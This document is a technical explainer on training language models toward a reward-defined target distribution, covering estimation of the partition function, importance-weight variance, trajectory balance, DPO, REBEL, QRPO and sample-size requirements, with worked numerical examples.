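# Estimating the normalizing constant and controlling importance-weight variance when training a language model toward a reward-defined target

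## The target, its normalizing constant and the weights

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities according to a reward, a number that scores each response. Most such methods push the model toward the responses with the highest reward. Some methods instead use the reward to define a target probability for each response, then train the model to match those targets. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, call the first approach reward maximization and the second distribution matching.

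In distribution matching, the scores that define the target do not add up to one. To turn them into probabilities, each score must be divided by the sum of the scores of every text the model could write. This sum is called the normalizing constant, or partition function. Nobody can compute it directly, so a training method has to estimate it or avoid needing it, often by weighting samples. The weights may differ from one another by factors of a hundred or more.

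### Why not simply maximize the reward?

Suppose a program scores answers to a mathematics problem as 1 or 0, and many different solutions score 1. A model that always gives the same correct solution has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its answers over all the correct solutions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds that infinitely many distributions reach this maximum, so the reward alone does not single one out.

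In practice, training often produces a narrow distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It used GRPO, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, with no penalty for drifting away from the original model. The trained prover did much better than the original on a single attempt, but the original did better when each had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. This loss of variety matters in theorem proving because a hard theorem may be provable only by an unusual approach.

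There is some evidence that matching a distribution helps. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model toward a reward-defined distribution and measured an average accuracy of 48.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO (the older algorithm from which GRPO descends) and 38.3% for GRPO. A language model judge also rated the solutions as considerably more varied. However, FlowRL trailed PPO on two benchmarks, and its loss differs from PPO's in other ways, such as how it treats long responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target.

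### The target

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. Training starts from a frozen language model, the reference model π_ref, and adjusts the parameters θ of a second copy, the policy π_θ. The reward is r(x,y). The unnormalized target gives each response the score

P(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(β r(x,y)).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly reward tilts the target. At β = 0 the score is the reference model's probability. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the score by e^β, so at large β a modest difference in reward outweighs a large difference in reference probability.

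Anyone with the reference model and the reward function can compute P for a given response. Its sum over all responses is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y P(y|x),

and dividing by it gives the target distribution p(y|x) = P(y|x) / Z(x). To sample in proportion to the score is to sample from p: a response with three times the score of another should turn up three times as often. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, already set out this position for text, with P computable and Z out of reach, and contrasted "RL-as-sampling" with the usual "RL-as-optimization".

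Korbak and colleagues, Dymetman and many others write r/β where the formula above has βr, so a β of 0.2 in their work is a β of 5 here.

The exponential form comes from a common version of reward maximization, one that subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(μ‖ν) is the average, over samples from μ, of log μ − log ν. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For any distribution μ over responses, a line of algebra gives

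E_μ[r] − (1/β) KL(μ‖π_ref) = (1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) KL(μ‖p).

The left side is the penalized reward. On the right, only the last term depends on μ, and it is zero when μ = p. So p is the unique maximizer, and (1/β) log Z(x) is the highest penalized reward any model could reach on that prompt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result in this form, and Korbak and colleagues gave an equivalent proof earlier. The distribution is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is named after Boltzmann and Gibbs, and through control theory in the 2000s. The paper notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

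### A running example

Take one prompt and a verifier that gives reward 1 to a correct response and 0 to any other. The reference model answers correctly 2% of the time, and β = 5. A wrong response keeps its reference probability as its score, since e^0 = 1. A correct one has its probability multiplied by e^5, which is about 148.4. Hence

Z = 0.98 + 0.02 · e^5 = 0.98 + 2.97 = 3.95,

and log Z = 1.37. Correct responses hold 2.97 / 3.95 of the target, or 75%.

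A starting accuracy of 2% is realistic for hard problems. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues measured 2.08% for their untrained base models on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. That figure is an average over problems, and accuracy on individual prompts will be well above or below it.

If the correct 2% is split between a common solution at 1.5% and a rare one at 0.5%, the target multiplies both by the same factor, 148.4 / 3.95 or about 37.6, which raises them to 56% and 19%. The rare solution is still a third as likely as the common one. As β grows further, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, and the target approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Kruszewski and colleagues use that limit as their target. They score a wrong answer 0 and a correct one at its reference probability, so the partition function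 is the share of the reference model's responses that pass the verifier. In the example it is 0.02, compared with 3.95 for the exponential target.

Even when the target keeps several answers likely, the trained policy may not. Dymetman built a case small enough to calculate exactly, with three possible tokens, sequences three tokens long, and a verifier that accepts a sequence when its first and last tokens agree. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy he trained could look back only one token, so it could not represent the rule. At the same β of 5, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, while the target puts close to half of its probability on the other six valid ones. The mismatch comes from the restricted policy and from the direction in which the training objective measures the distance to p. Kruszewski and colleagues also blame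 the choice of divergence and defend the target.

### Why nobody can add it up

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. A machine scoring a billion billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36 of them. Reasoning models write far more than 100 tokens. The limit in the FlowRL experiments was 8,192 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^40,960 sequences of that length.

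Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish with a negligible score, but summing over only the likely ones can still miss most of the total. In the example, correct responses make up 2% of what the reference model writes but contribute 2.97 of the 3.95, three quarters of the sum. A calculation that covered the most probable 98% of responses but missed the correct ones would give 0.98, a quarter of the true value.

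For a verifier with two outcomes, the sum reduces to the short formula above, which Dymetman states in general form as the reference model's error rate plus its accuracy times e^β. Computing Z is still difficult, because the accuracy on a given prompt is itself a sum over all responses. The example has an exact Z only because it stipulates the 2% accuracy. With a graded reward, knowing the accuracy would not be enough to compute Z.

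Each prompt in the training set needs its own estimate of the normalizing constant, because the sum runs over responses to that prompt, and both their probabilities and their rewards change with the prompt. At β = 5, with the same kind of verifier, the constant varies with prompt difficulty as follows.

| Accuracy of the reference model | Z | log Z | Share of correct responses in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
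| 0.1% | 1.15 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 2% | 3.95 | 1.37 | 75% |
| 50% | 74.7 | 4.31 | 99% |

The constant for the easiest prompt here is 65 times that for the hardest. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to infer a prompt's difficulty from a learned partition function. The last column also shows a practical problem with using a single β, which sets very different targets for different prompts. For correct answers to make up 90% of the target, the 2% prompt needs a β of about 6.1, while Dymetman calculates 2.2 for a prompt that the reference model already gets right half the time.

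### Importance weights

Sampling offers a way at the sum. Draw responses from some distribution q, the proposal, which could be the reference model, the current policy or anything else that can both generate text and report its probability. Give each response the importance weight w = P(y|x) / q(y|x). Then the average weight under q is the partition function:

E_q[w] = Σ_y q(y|x) · P(y|x) / q(y|x)

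= Σ_y P(y|x) = Z(x).

The result holds for any proposal q, good or bad, that gives some probability to every response that P does. Korbak and colleagues point out that when q is the policy itself, the average therefore stays at Z(x) throughout training, however the policy changes.

With the reference model as proposal, the weights in the example are 1 for a wrong response and 148.4 for a correct one. Their mean is 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 148.4 = 3.95, which equals Z. No single response has a weight near 3.95, and the more widely the weights vary around their mean, the more samples an estimate needs. If the proposal were the target p, every weight would equal Z and one sample would be enough, but sampling from p is the goal of the training.

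### The score and its zero mean

Training moves the policy by following gradients, and one gradient appears in nearly every formula. The score of a response is ∇ log π_θ(y|x), the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction that makes this response more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses it is zero, because ∇ log π_θ = ∇π_θ / π_θ:

E_πθ[∇ log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇π_θ(y|x) / π_θ(y|x)

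= Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to one, so no change of parameters can raise them all. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and answers correctly with probability s = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). Its score, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ, is 1 − s for a correct answer and −s for a wrong one. At s = 0.02, the average score is 0.02 · 0.98 − 0.98 · 0.02 = 0.

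Multiplying the score by any quantity that depends only on the prompt, such as Z(x) or log Z(x), therefore still gives an average of zero. This identity holds for the average over all responses, so the average over a small batch will usually differ from zero. It also requires samples from π_θ itself, which training systems often do not have.

### Two ratios with one name

Generating responses is slow, so a training system typically produces a large batch and then updates the policy several times on it. By the later updates, the policy differs from the version that generated the responses, a gap that *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls policy staleness. The usual correction multiplies each response's contribution by the staleness ratio, π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x), where π_θ is the current policy and π_old is the one that generated the response. PPO and GRPO apply the ratio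 token by token.

Many authors also call this ratio an importance weight. *FlowRL* trains toward a reward-defined target but uses the symbol w and the name "importance weight" for the staleness ratio. Korbak and colleagues have one formula that contains both P/q and π_θ/q, and they call π_θ/q the importance weight. By contrast, *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a weight toward the target that is already divided by Z, so the weights average 1.

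The example shows how the staleness ratio differs from the importance weights toward the target. Suppose the reference model generated the responses, and a few updates have since raised the policy's accuracy from 2% to 4%, changing the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another. The staleness ratio is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2 for a correct response and 0.96 / 0.98 ≈ 0.98 for a wrong one. Its average is 1, and *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this holds for any two policies. The importance weights toward the target are still 148.4 and 1, with an average of 3.95.

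Generating fresh samples removes staleness but does not even out the importance weights. If the 4% policy generates a new batch, every staleness ratio starts at exactly 1, while the importance weights are 74.2 for correct responses and 1.02 for wrong ones, and still average 3.95. The staleness ratio is needed to restore the zero-mean identity when old responses are used. For the one-parameter policy at 4%, the plain average of the score over the old responses is 0.02 · 0.96 − 0.98 · 0.04 = −0.02. Multiplying each score by its staleness ratio before averaging makes the result zero.

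Large systems often generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. This adds a further mismatch, because the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same response even with identical parameters. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) therefore splits the full correction into two factors, the staleness ratio and a discrepancy ratio between the two programs. Neither factor involves the reward or Z(x).

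## Where the constant enters the gradient, and when it can be avoided

The partition function Z(x) affects training only if it appears in the gradient of the loss. In a forward KL loss, the gradient for each prompt is divided by Z(x). In the trajectory balance loss, log Z(x) is an added term, which averages out under some sampling schemes and distorts the result under others. Pairwise losses cancel Z(x), and for certain rewards it has a short formula.

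### The constant as a multiplier

The forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π_θ), averages over samples from the target, and only its log π_θ term depends on the parameters, so

∇KL(p‖π_θ) = −Σ_y p(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

= −(1/Z(x)) Σ_y P(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

= −(1/Z(x)) E_q[w · ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

The second line substitutes P/Z for p, and the third introduces the importance weights. A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its weight.

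Korbak and colleagues work with a single target distribution over texts, with no prompts. In that setting 1/Z scales every gradient by the same factor, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate, so their update rule omits 1/Z.

With many prompts, each prompt's gradient has its own divisor, Z(x), and leaving it out multiplies that prompt's influence by Z(x). At β = 5, a prompt that the reference model solves half the time has Z = 74.7, against 3.95 for the running example, so the omission raises its weight relative to the running example by a factor of about 19.

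The one-parameter policy from the previous section shows the effect on the first step. If each prompt has its own parameter and the policy starts at the reference model, the gradient pushes the parameter up by the target accuracy minus the current accuracy.

| Accuracy of the reference model | Target accuracy | Push with 1/Z | Push without 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 75% | 0.73 | 2.9 |
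| 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 36.9 |

With 1/Z, the 2% prompt gets the strongest push because its policy is furthest from its target. Without 1/Z, the push on the 50% prompt is nearly 13 times as strong as on the 2% prompt. The last column equals (e^β − 1) · s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy and s(1 − s) is its derivative with respect to the parameter. So on the first step, the unnormalized update is the plain reward-maximizing gradient times the constant e^β − 1.

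A policy flexible enough to match every target would reach the same optimum under either weighting, because a sum of divergences with positive weights is zero only when each divergence is zero. But a language model shares its parameters among prompts and trains for a limited number of steps, so the weights influence which prompts it fits well.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a widely used method, implicitly drops the constant. It draws responses from the reference model, discards those that fail the verifier, and trains on the rest as ordinary text. Kruszewski and colleagues show that its gradient is the forward-KL gradient toward the correct-only target, without the factor 1/Z. With 100 samples per prompt, a prompt with a 2% pass rate supplies about two training texts, while one with a 50% pass rate supplies about 50. Averaging over each prompt's accepted responses corrects this imbalance,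 since dividing by the number accepted amounts to dividing by the estimated pass rate. A prompt with no accepted responses contributes nothing either way.

If Z(x) is computed in advance, an error in it changes the size of a prompt's gradient but not its direction. If the estimate is twice the true value, the gradient is half as large as it should be. That distortion is modest compared with the factor of 19 from leaving the constant out.

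### The logarithm as an added term

The trajectory balance loss squares the residual

δ(x,y) = log Z(x) + log π_θ(y|x) − log P(y|x).

The loss comes from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that build an object step by step and aim to produce each object in proportion to its reward. Several sequences of steps can lead to the same object, and the loss needs a second policy that runs backward from the finished object. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) notes that this backward policy equals 1 when the possible states form a tree. Text generated from left to right has this structure because only one order of steps leads to a given sequence of tokens.

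Neither P nor Z depends on the parameters, so the gradient of δ² for one response is 2δ · ∇log π_θ(y|x). Suppose the current policy generated the responses, and the training program treats them as fixed data. The average gradient is

E_πθ[2δ · ∇log π_θ] = 2 E_πθ[(log π_θ − log P) · ∇log π_θ] + 2 log Z(x) · E_πθ[∇log π_θ].

The last average is the mean score, which is zero, so log Z(x) drops out.

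What remains is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ‖p). Since δ = log π_θ − log p, that divergence is the average of δ under the policy. The product rule gives

∇KL(π_θ‖p) = E_πθ[δ · ∇log π_θ] + E_πθ[∇log π_θ],

and the second term is again zero. *Trajectory balance* (2022) derives this match, up to a constant factor, in an appendix. The reverse KL equals log Z(x) minus β times the KL-penalized reward of the previous section. On fresh samples, therefore, the trajectory balance update is on average the ordinary policy gradient for that penalized reward, multiplied by 2β.

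Any number that depends only on the prompt can replace log Z(x) without changing the expected gradient, because it acts as a baseline. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) likewise finds that, with fresh samples and any fixed backward policy, trajectory balance and reverse KL differ only in how they reduce gradient variance.

The first step of the running example shows what an error costs. The policy still equals the reference model, so log π_θ − log P is −5 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Write c for the number in the place of log Z. With the one-parameter policy, the expected reverse-KL gradient is

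0.02 · 0.98 · (c − 5) − 0.98 · 0.02 · c = −0.098

for every c. The noise does depend on c. With the true log Z of 1.37, the standard deviation of an estimate from one response is 0.49. An error of −2 raises it to 0.77, and an error of +2 lowers it to 0.21.

So the true log Z is not the baseline that minimizes gradient noise at the start of training. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) observe in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that (1/β) log Z(x) is the average penalized reward of the target distribution. It becomes an accurate baseline only as the policy approaches the target. At the target, an exact log Z makes every residual zero, which removes the gradient noise. An error of η in log Z instead makes every sampled gradient 2η times the score. These gradients average to zero but keep moving the parameters.

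### Samples from another distribution

Trajectory balance does not require fresh samples, which *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024) describes as a key advantage of GFlowNets over methods that minimize the reverse KL directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *DISA* that, with the exact constant and a fully flexible policy, the target is the unique minimizer of the loss under any fixed sampling distribution that gives every response some probability. All the residuals can be zero at once, so how often each response is sampled does not change the minimizer.

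An error η in log Z removes that guarantee. At the target, every residual equals η, so the average gradient over samples from a distribution μ is 2η · E_μ[∇log π_θ], which is generally not zero when μ differs from the policy.

Suppose the running example trains only on responses from the reference model, 98% of which are wrong. The target accuracy is 75%, but the loss is smallest at an accuracy of about 37% if log Z is too low by 1, and about 91% if it is too high by 1. When log Z is too low, a response's residual is zero only if the policy gives it e ≈ 2.7 times its target probability. The policy cannot do this for every response, because probabilities sum to one. It comes close for the wrong responses, which make up most of the samples. Their total probability becomes 63% instead of the target 25%, which leaves 37% for the correct responses.

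Weighting by the staleness ratio of the whole response restores the zero mean, so the error in log Z again acts as a baseline. Clipping the ratio, or applying it token by token, cancels the error only approximately. A method that reuses old responses therefore needs either a reliable correction for staleness or a reliable estimate of log Z.

### Differentiating through the sampling distribution

The derivation for fresh samples treated the responses as fixed data. The average loss E_πθ[δ²] also depends on the parameters in another way, because they determine which responses the policy produces. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) splits the complete gradient into two terms:

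∇E_πθ[δ²] = E_πθ[2δ · ∇log π_θ] + E_πθ[δ² · ∇log π_θ].

The paper calls the first term alone the semi-gradient. Ordinary training code computes only this term unless someone adds the second, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the random choice of tokens.

Wang and colleagues use the complete gradient in their analysis of a wrong constant. Their method, DISA, estimates the constant before training and then freezes it, so they needed to know what a permanent error would do. At the target every residual equals η, and the complete gradient is

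(2η + η²) · E_πθ[∇log π_θ] = 0.

The target therefore remains a stationary point for any error that depends only on the prompt.

A stationary point need not be a minimum, and Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with two possible outputs. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/2, the rewards are log 2 and 0, and β = 1. The unnormalized scores are 1 and 1/2, so Z = 3/2 and the target probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Now let the estimate of log Z be too low by 2. At the target both residuals are −2, and the average loss is 4. If the policy gives the first output a probability of 0.9, the residuals are about −1.70 and −3.20, and the average loss is

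0.9 · 1.70² + 0.1 · 3.20² ≈ 3.63.

A policy well away from the target has a lower loss than the target itself. Expanding the square explains how:

E_πθ[δ²] = E_πθ[(log π_θ − log p)²] + 2η · KL(π_θ‖p) + η².

When η is negative, the middle term falls as the policy moves away from the target, while the first term rises. Close to the target, the first term is about twice the KL divergence, so the loss is roughly η² + 2(1 + η) · KL(π_θ‖p). If η is below −1, the coefficient of the divergence is negative, so the target is a local maximum of the loss. In the example, moving the first probability from 0.667 to either 0.70 or 0.63 lowers the loss slightly. A policy trained with the complete gradient would drift away from the target, even though the gradient is zero there.

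The semi-gradient does not have this problem. Its average is twice the reverse-KL gradient for any value of η, so it moves the policy from 0.9 back to 2/3. The average loss rises from 3.63 to 4 as the policy improves. If the constant is wrong, a rising trajectory balance loss on fresh samples therefore does not mean that training is failing.

The complete gradient can also lower accuracy even when the constant is exact. At the start of the running example, the residual is 1.37 for a wrong response and −3.63 for a correct one. Correct responses have the larger squared residual, so the policy can reduce its average loss by producing fewer of them. With the one-parameter policy, the semi-gradient is −0.196, which alone would raise accuracy, but the second term is +0.221, so the sum lowers accuracy slightly. Continued descent would take accuracy from 2% toward zero, where the average loss is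 1.94, compared with 2.11 at the start. The target is still the global minimum, but gradient descent from this starting point moves away from it.

Matrenok and colleagues leave out the second term because they want the residual to be zero on every available response, and differentiating through the sampling would narrow the policy to responses where this is easy to achieve.

### Losses that cancel the constant

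The definition of the target can be rearranged to give the reward:

β r(x,y) = log[p(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes it:

β [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] = log[p(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[p(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). It substitutes π_θ for p on the right side and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded preferences. A related method, REBEL, fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards by least squares. Its loss is the squared difference between two trajectory balance residuals, so the constant and any error in it cancel. Neither method needs fresh samples.

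DPO loses some of the information in the reward because it uses only which response won. In the running example, the gap between the log-ratios of a correct and a wrong response should be exactly 5. A verifier always prefers the correct response, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 5 and has no finite optimum. REBEL uses the rewards themselves, so its optimum is a gap of 5. DPO also learns nothing from a pair of correct responses. REBEL fits a gap of zero to such a pair, which keeps the common solution three times as likely as the rare one.

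Both losses also fail to determine the overall level of the probabilities. If the policy makes both responses in a pair a thousand times less likely, neither loss changes, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody sampled. Pairs covering every possible response would rule this out, because the ratios and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine p, but real data cover very few responses. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training lowered the probabilities of both responses in a pair. They also object that when both responses are better than anything the current policy usually writes, an update may lower the probability of one of them.

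### Constants from a pass rate

The partition function Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their rewards are distributed. For a 0/1 reward, this gives the running example's formula, Z(x) = 1 − s + s · e^β, where s is the pass rate. On hard prompts, e^β magnifies any error in the estimate of s. In the running example, an estimated pass rate of 1% gives log Z = 0.91 and an estimate of 3% gives 1.69, while the true value is 1.37. Eight samples cannot produce estimates that close. They contain no correct response 85% of the time, which gives log Z = 0, and a single correct response gives 2.97. When the true pass rate is 50%, an estimate of 40% or 60% changes log Z by only about 0.2.

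With the correct-only target, the constant is just s, but the target differs from the exponential one and fewer losses can be used. Kruszewski and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between the two targets, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses. It equals the probability that the exponential target still gives to wrong responses, which is 25% in the running example. The correct-only target also gives zero probability to any correct response that the verifier rejects by mistake.

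Because the logarithm of a wrong answer's zero score is minus infinity, both trajectory balance and the reverse KL are infinite for any policy that ever answers wrongly. Kruszewski and colleagues instead use a family of divergences indexed by a number α, in which the score of a response is multiplied by

(p(y|x) / π_θ(y|x))^(1−α) − 1.

At α = 0 the method uses the forward KL with a constant baseline, and as α approaches 1 it approaches ordinary reward maximization. The partition function Z enters as the factor Z^(−(1 − α)). For a pass rate of 2%, this factor is 50 at α = 0, about 7 at α = 0.5, and 1.004 at α = 0.999. The method therefore becomes less sensitive to errors in Z as α approaches 1.

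In experiments with the Lean theorem prover, Z(x) was estimated at each step from the policy's four latest responses. Using a value computed beforehand from 128 samples of the reference model gave no clear advantage. Two features of the method help explain why the rougher estimate was adequate. When none of the four responses is correct, every multiplier equals −1, and so does the baseline, which is the average multiplier of the other responses. The prompt then contributes nothing to the gradient, whatever the value of Z(x). When a response is correct, a cap of 10 on the multiplier limits the effect of underestimating Z(x).

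The result may not carry over to hard prompts. The original model already solved 55% of the test problems on a single attempt, and the training set included only problems selected as solvable. At a pass rate of 2%, four samples from the reference model contain no correct response 92% of the time.

### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that its distribution is known in advance. Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses whose reward is no higher. If the original reward is continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The partition function becomes

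Z = ∫₀¹ e^(βu) du = (e^β − 1) / β.

At β = 5, Z is 29.5 for every prompt, so log Z is 3.38. Because this constant is known, QRPO can minimize the trajectory balance loss on single responses from any source.

Using quantiles changes the target because they keep the order of the rewards but discard their size. The gap between two rewards makes no difference if no other responses fall between them. At β = 5, the new target raises the probability only of responses whose quantile exceeds log Z / β ≈ 0.68. These are the top 32% of the reference model's responses on every prompt, even when all of them are poor. The new target makes a response at most e^5 / 29.5 ≈ 5 times as likely as under the reference model, while the original target makes correct responses 37.6 times as likely.

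Matrenok and colleagues interpret the new target as close to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the convention used here, N = β + 1, so β = 5 corresponds to the best of six. Applying a function f to the quantile gives other targets, whose constant, Z = ∫₀¹ e^(βf(u)) du, is still the same for every prompt. For example, f(u) = log u gives Z = 1/(β + 1).

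Quantiles suit a graded reward much better than a 0/1 verifier. In the running example, a correct response has quantile 1 and a wrong one has quantile 0.98, because 98% of responses have a reward of zero or less. At β = 5, this gap of 0.02 raises the target accuracy only from 2% to 2.2%. The formula for continuous rewards also gives the wrong constant. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the probability of each value and add up the terms. This corrects the constant but does not widen the gap. With a 0/1 verifier, the pass-rate formula keeps the intended target and takes no more computation.

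QRPO still needs samples because the quantile is unknown. Ten reference responses estimate a quantile near 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.16, which at β = 5 becomes an error of 0.8 in the residual. A quantile error can never exceed 1, so its effect on the residual is bounded, whereas the error in an estimated log Z can be arbitrarily large when rewards are unbounded. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and β = 10, a usable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10^40 samples. However, quantile errors differ between responses to the same prompt, so they cannot act as a harmless baseline, as a per-prompt error in log Z can.

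The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. More reference responses steadily improved the result when the training responses came from the reference model. When they came from a stronger model, one to three were nearly enough, because most of the training responses outranked the reference model's. The best models on one of the two chat datasets used a single reference response. The estimated quantile is then 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise, so the method uses hardly more information than a pairwise comparison.

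QRPO's gains over pairwise methods are uneven. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO and 26.1% with REBEL. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the same model had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6% with QRPO and 47.7% with DPO when trained on the first chat dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second dataset, the two methods tied at 38.8%. Every method had the same large tuning budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, QRPO changes the target as well as the loss, so these results do not separate the benefit of knowing Z from the effect of the new target.

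The settings that worked best weaken one argument for single-response training, that it controls where the probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues report their best chat results at a β of about 3,300 in the convention used here. At that value, only about the top 0.2% of the reference model's responses should gain probability, so training lowers the probability of nearly every response it samples from that model and relies on generalization to raise the probability of better ones. The researchers observed rapid improvement followed by sharp degradation in this regime and advise against it for models that must handle many tasks.

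## How many samples the weights demand

The average importance weight of N responses, written Ẑ, is an estimate of the partition function that is right on average for any proposal q, but its error depends on how widely the weights vary. For independent draws, the variance of the average is Var(w)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by Z gives the relative error

SD(Ẑ) / Z = √(CV²(w) / N), with CV²(w) = Var(w) / Z².

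In the running example, with the reference model as proposal, the mean of the squared weights is 0.98 · 1² + 0.02 · 148.4² = 441.5. Dividing by Z² = 15.6 gives 28.3, and subtracting 1 gives CV² = 27.3. The relative error is therefore 185% with 8 responses and 52% with 100. Reducing it to 10% takes about 2,700 responses for this prompt.

The standard deviation describes the spread of Ẑ poorly when batches are small. With a batch size of 8, 85% of batches contain no correct response and give Ẑ = 1, and most of the others give 19.4. Neither figure is near the true value of 3.95. Ẑ is right on average because the rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but its logarithm is too low on average.

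### Chi-squared divergence and effective sample size

Since w/Z = p/q, the squared coefficient of variation is also a measure of distance between the target and the proposal:

CV²(w) = E_q[(p/q − 1)²] = χ²(p‖q).

The squared coefficient of variation of the weights, CV², is the chi-squared divergence of the target p from the proposal q, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) builds its review around ρ = 1 + CV², the second moment of p/q under the proposal.

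The effective sample size follows from the same two averages. Dividing the top and bottom of its definition by N² gives

The effective sample size (ESS) of N samples with importance weights w satisfies ESS / N = (average of w)² / (average of w²) ≈ 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Reaching a given ESS therefore takes about N ≈ ESS · (1 + CV²) samples.

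In the running example the fraction is 1/28.3, or 3.5%, so 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 35 equally weighted ones. The approximation holds only for large N. For 8 responses it predicts an ESS of 0.28, but the ESS can never be below 1. The ESS computed from a batch of 8 would usually be 8, because most such batches contain no correct response and so have equal weights. This makes the ESS an unreliable way to detect problems during a run.

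The same quantity, ρ, also controls the error in estimating other averages under the target, such as its share of correct responses. A common estimate divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which cancels Z. For any function with values between −1 and 1, Agapiou and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 4ρ/N. The squared error cannot exceed 4, so in the running example the bound is useful only when N exceeds 28.

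*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the variance of a weighted average of gradients as the variance of a single gradient divided by the ESS, assuming that the gradients and weights are only weakly correlated. That assumption is doubtful when the weights are for a reward-defined target. In the one-parameter policy, for example, the score is positive for exactly the responses with the large weight.

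### A larger β

For a 0/1 verifier and a reference model with pass rate s,

CV² = s(1 − s)(e^β − 1)² / (1 − s + s·e^β)².

At s = 0.02, the formula gives the following values.

| β | CV² | ESS fraction | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 61% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 27.3 | 3.5% | 1.37 |
| 10 | 48.8 | 2.0% | 6.09 |
| 15 | 49.0 | 2.0% | 11.09 |

As β grows, CV² levels off at (1 − s)/s = 49, where s is the pass rate. When β is large, wrong responses contribute almost nothing to Z, so estimating Z amounts to estimating s and multiplying by e^β. Multiplying by e^β does not change the relative error, so the relative error no longer depends on β.

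The logarithm behaves differently, because a batch with no correct response gives log Ẑ = 0 at every β. The size of its error is therefore log Z, which grows by about 1 for each unit of β. At β = 15, such a batch underestimates log Z by 11.1, while a batch of 8 with one correct response overestimates it by only 1.8. For comparison, an error of −1 halved the running example's accuracy when trajectory balance used only reference samples.

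The remedy is to draw enough samples that the batch is likely to contain a correct response. At a pass rate of s = 2%, 149 responses give a 95% chance of at least one correct response. In general, about 3/s responses are needed for the same chance, whatever the value of β. With 149 responses and β = 5, the relative error of Ẑ is still 43%.

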